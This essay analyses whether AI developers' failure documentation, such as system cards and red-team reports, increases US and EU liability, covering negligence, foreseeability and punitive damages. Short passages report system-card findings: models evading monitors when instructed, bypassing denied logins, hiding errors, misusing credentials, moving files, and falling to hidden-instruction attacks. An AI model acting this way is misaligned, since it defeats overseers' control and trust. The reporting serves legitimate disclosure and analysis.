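# Does Documenting Known AI Failure Modes Increase Developer Liability and Discourage Disclosure?

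## What developers record about model failures, and how a civil case proceeds

Companies that build AI models test them for failure modes, which are recurring ways a model behaves wrongly or dangerously, and publish some of what they find. In the United States, injured people and state attorneys general have begun to quote these publications in lawsuits as proof that a developer knew of a danger. If a written record of a failure makes a company easier to sue, the company has a reason to test, record and publish less, and its users would then know less about the product.

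Suppose a team is testing a chatbot a few weeks before launch. In short exchanges, the model responds to a mention of suicide by giving the number of a crisis line. In simulated conversations of several hundred messages, it sometimes stops doing this, and occasionally it answers a question it should refuse. The team has a partial fix and must decide whether to write the finding down, and then whether to tell the public. A written record helps get engineers working on the problem and lets managers consider a delay. It also shows when the company knew about the problem, so if a user is later harmed after a long conversation, it is the first document a plaintiff's lawyer will want.

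The example resembles a real disclosure. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The date could matter a good deal in court because ChatGPT was already in wide use.

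A company can document an AI system completely without publishing any of the documentation, as Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group. Compliance staff still use internal documents to rank risks, and executives use them to decide whether to launch. Even if a finding is never written down, a lawyer can question the testers about it under oath.

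### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers | Main readers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The team that built the model | Intended use, test results, limitations | Engineers and firms choosing a model | Usually |
| System card | The developer's safety and research staff, often with results from outside testers | Safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks of a deployed system | Researchers, officials, journalists, business customers | Usually, with some details held back |
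| Red-team report | Staff or hired outsiders who try to make the model fail | Which attacks worked, and how often | The people who must fix the weaknesses | Seldom in full; summaries appear in system cards |
| Incident report | Staff who dealt with a harmful or near-harmful event | What happened, why, and what the company changed | Managers, regulators, other companies | Sometimes |

The model card came out of research on biased software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, points out that systematic errors in products such as face recognition had come to light only after they harmed people. It proposes a record of one to two pages under nine headings, which include basic details, intended use, test results for different demographic groups, and caveats. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on unsuitable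 uses. The expected readers include people affected by a model, who might use the card "to pursue remedies," though not necessarily through a lawsuit.

Disclosure practices soon became uneven. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, describes how Meta listed the training data of its LLaMA model source by source but gave only a general description for LLaMA 2. OpenAI declined to describe the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. NTIA observed that without a common standard, readers have trouble telling whether a developer is being deliberately vague or doesn't know. A court may have to decide which is true, because a company that knew of a danger and didn't disclose it is in a different legal position from one that didn't know.

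System cards have the same origin and have become much longer. In OpenAI's PDF of a recent one, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), the table of contents lists sections beyond page 70. One section reports tests for the failure in the opening example. A simulated user, built to be difficult, talks with the model at length about self-harm, emotional reliance or mental health, and the conversation changes according to the model's replies. Older tests scored only the final response, but here the testers score every message the model sends and report the share that breaks no safety policy. OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

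The card also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to try. In simulated office work at the highest effort setting, Astra looked for a way around a barrier, such as a denied login, in 19% of test runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawyer could quote the 19% as an admission or the drop from 64% as proof of care. OpenAI includes warnings about how to read such figures. For instance, the mental health error rates do not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

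A change log at the front records later corrections. On September 9, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On September 22, it revised health scores because it had set up the earlier test incorrectly. Logging these corrections is good scientific practice, but it also gives outsiders a record of what the company believed and when it changed its mind.

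Other cards are about as frank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes safety results as mixed compared with the earlier model and raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low." OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), who regularly reviews system cards, praises OpenAI for plainly reporting that resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards, had declined. Mowshowitz also remarks that much of the material has to be in a card in case something goes wrong. That is one reader's impression, but it is consistent with a card having to serve as both a research report and a possible court exhibit.

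Red-team findings mostly reach the public through these cards. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra. Each hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read while doing a task. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker has 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies generally keep the underlying working papers private, including the attacks and the arguments over how serious they are. They have a sound safety reason to do so, since a full list of working attacks would help attackers.

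Outsiders also test models without being invited to. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. A developer cannot control whether such a report appears, and once it does, the developer will find it hard to say that nobody had raised the problem.

Incident reports describe events rather than tests, although an event may occur during a test. On September 16, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents and was starting a new process for raising safety problems internally. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the incidents included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. All involved unreleased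 models, so they are less direct evidence for someone hurt by a released product. In another 2026 account, OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

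One failure can appear in several documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came two months after the August 2025 post on long conversations. It included baseline tests for conversations about distress and claimed a cut of 65 to 80% in responses that fell short. The Decoder reported OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes in May to address risk that builds up gradually, and the Astra tests followed in September. A plaintiff can read this sequence as showing that OpenAI knew about the danger for a year, while the company can read it as showing a year of repairs. Both readings are fair, and a court would have to decide which one bears on the legal claim.

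### The claims a plaintiff can bring

Suppose the team in the example launches its chatbot, a user dies by suicide after a conversation of many hours, and the family sues. Its lawyers will probably bring several claims, and what the developer knew matters in a different way for each.

- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, where that failure causes harm.
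- A product defect is a flaw, often in the design, that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, and in many states the plaintiff can win without proving that the maker was careless.
- Failure to warn means that the maker gave no adequate warning of a danger that it knew of or should have known of.
- Deception, under consumer protection law, is a false or misleading statement or omission about something that matters to a customer's decision.
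- Punitive damages are money above compensation, which a court awards to punish and deter conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

Punitive damages are a remedy rather than a claim, so the family must first win on one of the others.

### From complaint to trial

The case begins with a complaint, in which the family sets out what it says happened and what it wants. The family's lawyers cannot yet see the company's files, so public documents are especially useful to them. They can quote a system card and give its date. Everything in the complaint is still an allegation that no judge has examined. Even if the quotation is accurate, the conclusion the lawyers draw from it may be wrong.

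The developer will usually file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the family would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and, in federal court, decides whether they make the claim plausible, a standard the Supreme Court set out in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A bare statement that the company "knew" carries little weight, so the complaint is stronger if it cites a page in which the company itself describes the failure. Relying on that page can also help the developer, because the judge can generally read the whole document, including any caveat the complaint left out. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the case may continue, though news reports sometimes treat the ruling as a judgment on what the company did.

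The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The family's lawyers can demand files and messages, send written questions, and examine employees under oath. Their requests must be relevant and proportionate to the case, but they can still cover a lot of material. The lawyers can also use a published card to decide what to request. If it mentions a test of long conversations, they can ask for the transcripts, the earlier drafts and the emails about whether the score was good enough for launch. The company normally has to hand over the team's unpublished page too, unless a privilege (a rule that keeps certain communications out of discovery and trial) protects it. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, including the unpublished page, and a court can penalize it for failing to do so.

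After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it when there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors the side that asked. If the developer argues that nobody could have expected the failure, the team's page may raise enough doubt to send that question to a jury. The developer can also use test records to show what it checked and fixed. A judge who refuses summary judgment has not decided that the family is right.

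At trial, the jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides the facts. The family must generally show that its account is more likely true than not, and many states require stronger proof for punitive damages. Courts ordinarily exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but they usually admit a company's own statement when its opponent offers it. So the family can easily show the jury the system card's admissions, but a developer that offers the same card to prove that its tests went well may need a witness or an exception to the rule.

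Even a damning page in a system card proves only part of the family's case. They must still show that safeguards failed in this conversation and that the failure contributed to the death, and the chat log will probably matter more for that than any system card. Most civil suits end before plaintiffs have to prove these things. Many settle, commonly with no admission of fault, which leaves unresolved what the developer knew.

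A suit by a state attorney general proceeds in much the same way, but the state can often demand documents before it files, and it usually seeks penalties and a change in the company's conduct.

### Two separate questions

The team's dilemma raises a legal question and a behavioral one. The legal question is whether documenting a failure raises the developer's exposure, meaning its chance of losing a case and the amount it would then have to pay. Statutes, court rulings and the rules of evidence can answer that at least partly. The behavioral question is whether fear of exposure makes companies test, write or publish less, and answering it requires evidence of how people inside those companies act.

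Whether documenting failures increases liability and whether it discourages disclosure are separate questions. The team's lawyer may overestimate the legal risk and advise silence, so the public loses information that would not have hurt the company in court. Or the lawyer may be right about the risk and the company may publish anyway, because customers expect a system card or a law now requires one. A ruling that lets a jury see a system card is therefore weak evidence that developers will stop writing them, and an engineer's complaint that the legal department cut a paragraph is weak evidence that the paragraph would have hurt the company in court.

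## How a documented failure bears on foreseeability

Of the claims an injured user can bring, negligence depends most openly on what the developer could have anticipated. It is also the claim that most clearly applies to AI companies. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls it the only tort liability that plainly covers them under existing US law, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue.)

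### The four parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the patient is hospitalized. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Foreseeability can come up under duty, breach and causation.

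Judges decide whether a duty exists, and they have often found none where the harm seemed unforeseeable. In 2010, the American Law Institute adopted a version of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, its summary of the law for judges and lawyers, that excludes foreseeability from the decision about duty (Steenson, 2023). The Iowa Supreme Court had already admonished Iowa courts not to consider foreseeability in that decision in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) (Sloven, 2015, *Who Could Have Seen This Coming?*). A Restatement does not bind courts, though, and many still consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists.

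Whether foreseeability is part of duty or breach affects who judges the developer's documents. If it is part of duty, the developer can ask a judge to end the case on the ground that nobody could have expected the harm. If it is part of breach, a jury normally reads the test reports and decides whether the harm was foreseeable. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, describes the Restatement's approach as a deliberate attempt to stop judges from taking that decision away from juries. A judge can still end the case if no reasonable jury could find for the patient.

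To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that it came from one of the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. In the standard illustration, which Zipursky repeats, a father hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because it might go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable in negligence for that injury. Similarly, a test report on the chatbot's tendency to reveal private information proves that the developer knew the model had a flaw, but it does little to help the claim of the patient who took the wrong dose.

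A negligence claim can fail for lack of a compensable injury even when the developer foresaw the harm. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Without a change in the law, the customer may have no negligence claim, even if the developer had clearly documented the malfunction.

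### Weighing the risk against the cost of a fix

The best-known account of breach comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, all six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

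In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L.

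Hand put no numbers into the formula. The court held only that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and it made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) states the same factors in words: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. The word "foreseeable" changes the calculation slightly because, as Zipursky explains, it calls for the probability a reasonable person would have estimated at the time, even if hindsight shows that the real probability was higher. A developer's test report is useful to both sides because it provides an estimate from that time.

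Suppose the developer finds in testing that the model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 50,000 medical conversations, and users have 10 million medical conversations with it a year. Suppose also that 1% of the dangerous answers injure someone, at an average cost of $1.5 million per injury.

- 10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200 dangerous answers a year
- 200 × 1% = 2 injuries a year
- 2 × $1.5 million = $3 million in expected harm a year

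If a fix costs $1 million a year and removes the problem, the burden of the fix (B) is less than the expected harm (P × L), and the developer is negligent if it does nothing. If the fix costs $5 million, the same report supports the defense, because the developer can show that it measured the risk and that the fix cost more than the expected harm.

The result depends on more than the failure rate, as some variations show.

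| Yearly cost of the fix | Medical conversations a year | Share of failures the fix prevents | Expected harm it prevents | Is it negligent not to fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 million | All | $3 million | Yes |
| $5 million | 10 million | All | $3 million | No |
| $1 million | 10 million | One fifth | $0.6 million | No |
| $5 million | 30 million | All | $9 million | Yes |

In the last row, the model is no worse than before, but three times as many people are using it. A report that justified the developer's decision not to fix the failure at launch may prove carelessness two years later if nobody repeated the calculation.

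An expensive fix is also seldom the only option. Suppose that sending dosage questions to a checked reference source would cost $200,000 a year and prevent a tenth of the injuries, avoiding $300,000 in expected harm. The developer should do it even if it was right to reject the $5 million fix. But B includes more than engineering costs. If a fix makes the model refuse thousands of harmless medical questions, some users will go without good advice, and that loss counts against the fix.

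The estimate of expected harm is uncertain because tests can supply the figure of 1 in 50,000 but can't show how many users act on a bad answer and get hurt. If that share is between 0.2% and 3%, expected harm is between $600,000 and $9 million, so the $5 million fix could cost more or less than the expected harm. Jurors may not do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the instruction doesn't mention a formula. They may react badly to a company that predicted two injuries a year and decided they were too expensive to prevent, and in some cases they could award punitive damages as a result.

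### What a developer should have known

Even if the developer never wrote down the failure rate, or never looked for it, the patient can still win by proving constructive knowledge, meaning that the developer should have known. Under the Restatement, the question is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, so it does not matter that this developer failed to. Zipursky notes that, according to the official comments, reasonable care sometimes requires a person to find out how likely an injury is.

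Courts hold manufacturers to a higher standard than ordinary people. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued companies that had made asbestos products. The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against them. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert, keep up with scientific discoveries, and test its products as thoroughly as their danger warrants. Witnesses described dozens of articles on asbestos and health published before 1935. The evidence also indicated that none of the companies had ever tested its product's effect on insulation workers, and they were held liable despite having no damaging test results in their files.

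In the medical example, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need to run about 150,000. Whether the duty requires that many depends on whether a reasonable developer would run them, which is again a matter of comparing the cost, B, with P × L. Automated testing lowers that cost. Once the model is in use, the failure occurs about four times a week, so a jury might also ask why nobody was monitoring real conversations.

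California has a stricter rule for warnings, which its Supreme Court set out in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case. In a product liability claim for failure to warn, the plaintiff need not show that the manufacturer was careless, only that it gave no adequate warning of a risk that was "known or knowable" from the best scientific knowledge generally recognized at the time. The court gave the example of a manufacturer whose internal tests lead it to discount a danger that other scientists have reported. The manufacturer might avoid liability for negligence, because trusting its own results was reasonable, but it would still be liable under the warning rule.

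The rule does not cover risks that nobody could have discovered. The court in *Anderson* reasoned that no one can warn of an unknowable risk, and that liability for such risks would turn manufacturers into insurers. It let manufacturers present evidence of the state of scientific knowledge. The California Supreme Court later applied the same rule to prescription drugs. Stanley Mosk, one of the judges in *Anderson*, objected that the rule often differed little from negligence in practice, since the plaintiff has to prove actual or constructive knowledge either way.

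If courts treat chatbots as products, this rule lets one company's published safety research, such as a system card, help prove what every company could have known. After OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, even a competitor that had published nothing about the problem would have had trouble arguing that it was undiscoverable.

So not writing a risk down gives the developer some protection, but only a limited amount. Without an internal report, the patient needs expert witnesses to prove what testing would have found. Ramakrishnan notes that such experts may be scarce, because many people with the right knowledge have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. The patient must also show that better testing would have led the developer to prevent this injury. A report that identifies the failure and proposes a fix makes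 both much easier to prove. It makes little difference for a well-known problem such as invented facts, and the most difference for a new failure that only the developer's staff could have found, which is also the kind the public most needs to hear about.

### How specific the knowledge must be

Whether an injury is foreseeable depends on how specifically the developer must have foreseen it. If it were enough to know that models make mistakes, which every developer knows, every injury would be foreseeable and the requirement would not rule out any claims. But if the patient had to prove that the developer foresaw this particular answer about this particular drug, no injury from a chatbot would be foreseeable, since a model can produce an unlimited number of different answers.

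Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require the developer to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. The parties can still dispute how broadly to define that kind of harm. Zipursky calls the meaning of foreseeability "accordion-like." The Restatement's drafters preferred to ask which risks made the conduct careless, partly because a foreseeability test leaves it uncertain "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time."

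A detailed report of a failure carries more legal risk than a vague one because it makes it easier to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, although engineers can do far more with the detail. A patient injured by a dangerous dose gains little from a warning that "the model may be inaccurate," whereas "the model recommends dangerous doses in 1 of 50,000 medical conversations" describes almost exactly what happened. Detail can occasionally help the developer too. If the tests found the failure only in questions about children's medicines, and the injured patient is an adult who asked about something else, the developer can argue that this was a different risk.

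If a stranger uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer, the stranger's crime does not automatically excuse the developer. Conduct can be negligent when it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong. *Carroll Towing* is a milder example. The men who adjusted the lines did not work for the barge's owner, but Hand thought the owner should have expected that hurried harbor workers might be careless.

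Cases in which someone deliberately uses a model to commit a crime are harder. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a particular woman, and later killed her. The court held that therapists can owe a duty of care to the person in danger, relying heavily on the foreseeability of the harm. Under the Restatement (Third), however, even highly foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty to protect someone from a danger that the defendant did not create. A hospital suing over an attack carried out with a model would argue that the developer helped create the danger by releasing the model. If the court agreed, a red-team report showing that the model could carry out such an attack would be strong evidence of breach.

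Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may sometimes need to block claims of this kind. A model that can find security holes is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and heavy liability might lead developers to withhold it from both. Courts can rule that there is no duty where liability would harm the community too much. Ramakrishnan would still allow some misuse claims, for example against a company that fails to install readily available monitoring and so misses strong signs that a user is in distress.

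### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Even a diligent developer will not find every failure in a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks negligence law fails for this reason. A negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil argues that if a harmful behavior emerges in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, there was no such precaution, and the injured person gets no compensation.

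Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Courts have reasoned this way before. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that the model's behavior was unpredictable. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense. Each had argued instead that it took reasonable precautions.

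The reply is persuasive about the law, but the evidence from court filings is limited. The early suits mostly concern suicide and delusions, which developers were already testing for, so unpredictability would have been a poor defense anyway. No court has yet considered a serious injury from a failure that nobody had thought of. In such a case, a general admission might matter more than a specific test result. OpenAI's September 2026 correction to its Astra card, which warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, would show that the company knew some risk remained. The patient would still have to show that the remaining risk was too large to justify release, and the warning does not give a number for P.

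Ramakrishnan argues more broadly that negligence is flexible enough for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. Product liability may not cover a model that is stolen or that escapes during internal testing, because nobody sold it, whereas a duty of care can cover both. Negligence also gives a company a reason to take precautions even when a disaster would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the company is liable however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. If care is a defense, it does have a reason, and its lawyers can tell managers that good testing may save the company.

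Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to get to a jury with no further evidence of carelessness. The chat log would then provide much of the evidence that plaintiffs now get from internal test reports. The developer would have more need of those reports, to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Plaintiffs would still look for damaging ones, since proof of serious wrongdoing increases what a jury is likely to award.

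Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company which investigates a danger would still create evidence against itself, on causation as well as knowledge. The same logic can affect how a company releases a model, because logs from its own servers may prove that an attacker used the model. If the company instead publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no logs, and victims will struggle to show which model was involved. The riskier release can therefore be harder to sue over. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules cannot fully correct these incentives, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks before anyone is harmed. The argument draws on incentives and experience with toxic substances, and does not measure how AI companies behave.

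### The foreseeability paradox

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on how people understand machines. The paradox is that ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behavior by instinct, and the developers who could learn to predict it have the least incentive to do so.

The legal idea of foreseeability developed among people, who are fairly good at guessing what other people will do, but AI systems fail in stranger ways. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves but had learned to recognize snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. In an experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude ran a small shop and stocked it with cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. This strangeness is harder to notice in chatbots because they sound human, and people have tended to credit them with human thoughts since ELIZA, a simple chatbot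 from the 1960s. A model's explanation of its own behavior can also be convincing but wrong.

Rane would judge each party by how responsibly it acted on what it knew, or could have known, about the system. Regulators would require testing and publication, and courts would use the results to decide who should have foreseen what. Developers could use published analyses of the model's behavior and independent third-party tests to rebut legal presumptions about their systems, so good documentation would give them a way to reduce liability.

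The weakness in the first half is that a suit against a developer does not usually depend on what an ordinary person could predict. *Borel* already holds manufacturers to an expert's standard and requires them to test. Rane's evidence matters more when the developer blames someone else. Tesla, for example, argued that a driver using its Autopilot system should have paid attention and intervened to prevent a fatal crash, but the jury did not accept that this cleared the company. When people cannot anticipate how a system will fail, it is less reasonable to expect them to catch the failure in time.

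The second half is harder to dismiss, but it creates a problem for Rane's solution. If courts judge developers by what they knew, a developer can improve its legal position by knowing less. A duty to test reduces this advantage only when a plaintiff can prove what the missing tests would have shown. Rane's proposal therefore depends on regulators forcing developers to run the tests. It would also require analyses of the full scope of a model's behavior, which nobody can yet produce for a system that will answer almost any question.

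### The European Union's approach

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the developer's state of mind much less important. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Damage includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, so if a chatbot caused someone's serious depression, that person could have a claim without any physical injury.

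In the medical example, then, the developer could not escape liability simply by showing that it had sensibly weighed the $5 million cost of the fix. The court would ask whether people are entitled to expect that a chatbot will not recommend dangerous doses, though it might also consider what a safer design would have involved.

Test reports remain useful as evidence of the defect. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's note for businesses, warns that an AI tool may count as defective if the manufacturer learned of harmful output through red-teaming and could foresee consumers using the tool in a way that produces it. This slightly overstates the importance of the manufacturer's knowledge. A tool that gives dangerous advice can be defective even if its manufacturer did not know about the problem, and the report mainly helps to prove how the tool behaves.

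Knowledge still matters because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. What the company itself knew is irrelevant, so having no record of the defect does not help. The relevant period includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which can last for years for a chatbot that receives regular updates. If a failure that nobody could have found at launch becomes discoverable six months later, the defense no longer covers it.

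The directive also gives injured people access to documents, which many European legal systems have traditionally restricted far more than American ones. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, and a developer with thorough test records is better placed to do so than one with none.

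For the largest models, having no records may be unlawful. CMS points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A developer of such a model that avoided writing down the dosage failure could face a penalty under the Act. The injured patient could also argue that the missing tests breached mandatory safety rules and that the court should therefore presume a defect.

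## How a documented failure bears on recklessness and punitive damages

The patient who took the wrong dose can win a negligence case without proving that the developer knew about the failure. Punitive damages are harder to win because they depend on the developer's state of mind. The patient usually has to prove what people at the company actually knew, and a dated test report may be the best evidence of that.

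Punitive damages can also be much larger than compensation, since they depend on the company's conduct and wealth as well as the patient's injuries. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that they should seldom go far above nine times the compensation. But California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so a developer there has to pay them itself.

### What the patient must prove

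Recklessness under Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) requires that the defendant know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same position. The precaution must also be so small a burden compared with the danger that failing to take it shows indifference to the risk.

Suppose the developer's managers had seen the failure rate from the tests and knew how many medical conversations users have each year. If those figures would make the danger obvious to anyone, the managers couldn't defend themselves by saying they had never multiplied the two together. If nobody had measured the failure rate and no user had complained, the managers would have known neither the risk nor the facts that would reveal it. The patient could still claim negligence, but would struggle to prove recklessness.

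The cost of the precaution matters more for recklessness than for negligence. If the developer carelessly turned down a $1 million fix that would have prevented $3 million in harm, a jury might see a bad decision rather than indifference. If a $20,000 filter would have prevented the same harm, the benefit was 150 times the cost, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving it out. The Restatement does not set a minimum ratio.

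States set their own rules for punitive damages, and California's are stricter than the Restatement's definition of recklessness. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, the patient must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, which the Judicial Council of California's jury instructions equate with "highly probable." Malice can exist without intent to hurt anyone, because the statute's definition includes "despicable conduct" done with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that drunk driving can qualify as malice if the circumstances show that the driver consciously disregarded the probable consequences.

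A company can also be liable for punitive damages over an employee's wrongful act only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the act, authorized it, approved it afterwards, or knowingly employed an unfit person with conscious disregard for others' safety. A managing agent is someone whose decisions ultimately determine company policy, regardless of job title.

It therefore matters who read the test report. A report that only the testers saw does not by itself show that anyone in charge disregarded the danger, but one attached to the memo on which executives approved the launch comes close to showing it. This gives companies a perverse incentive to keep bad results from senior staff. The rule protects a company less when the failure appears in its system card, because executives would have trouble claiming they didn't know about a risk the company had published.

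The EU's product liability directive provides only for compensation, so a European patient's award under it does not increase if the developer knew about the defect.

### What the company did with the finding

A developer can know about a risk without disregarding it, so what it did after finding a failure usually matters more than the fact that it found one. Every developer releases models with known failures, and a rule that punished developers just for knowing about them would punish the ones that test most.

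| Response to the dosage failure | What the files contain | Likely bearing on conscious disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A change to the model and a new test in which the failure no longer appears | Good evidence of care |
| Monitored, with reasons | The estimated harm, the fixes considered, and a failure rate at which the company will act | Usually evidence of care, if the reasons were sound and the monitoring took place |
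| Accepted without explanation | The finding, followed by approval to launch | Unclear, and a jury may assume the worst |
| Ignored | Repeated warnings to managers, with no reply | Strong evidence of disregard, especially if a fix was cheap |

If an update brings the dosage failure back after the company has fixed it, and nobody reruns the test, the old report proves that the company knew what to look for. Failing to rerun the test may be negligent, but it falls well short of conscious disregard, because the managers believed they had solved the problem.

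A decision to monitor creates obligations. Suppose the developer writes that it will add the $5 million fix if the failure rate rises above 1 in 20,000. If the rate reaches 1 in 10,000 and the developer does nothing for six months, its own plan shows that it considered that rate unacceptable. Without the plan, the patient's lawyers would have to argue about what rate was acceptable.

If the file contains a finding and an approval but no reasons for the approval, the executives can still explain their reasons at trial. Even if those reasons were good, a jury may suspect that the executives thought of them after the patient sued. A few sentences written at the time are more believable. Law firms that defend companies give similar advice. After a 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* (2026) recommended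 that companies document the reasoning and safety considerations behind their design decisions.

Unanswered warnings are the most dangerous record for a developer to have. The patient must still show that the warnings reached someone with authority and concerned the kind of harm that occurred.

### Wilful blindness

Courts in many areas of law treat wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, as equivalent to knowledge. A manager who suspects a failure but avoids running the test, because knowledge would expose the company to punishment, may therefore not protect the company.

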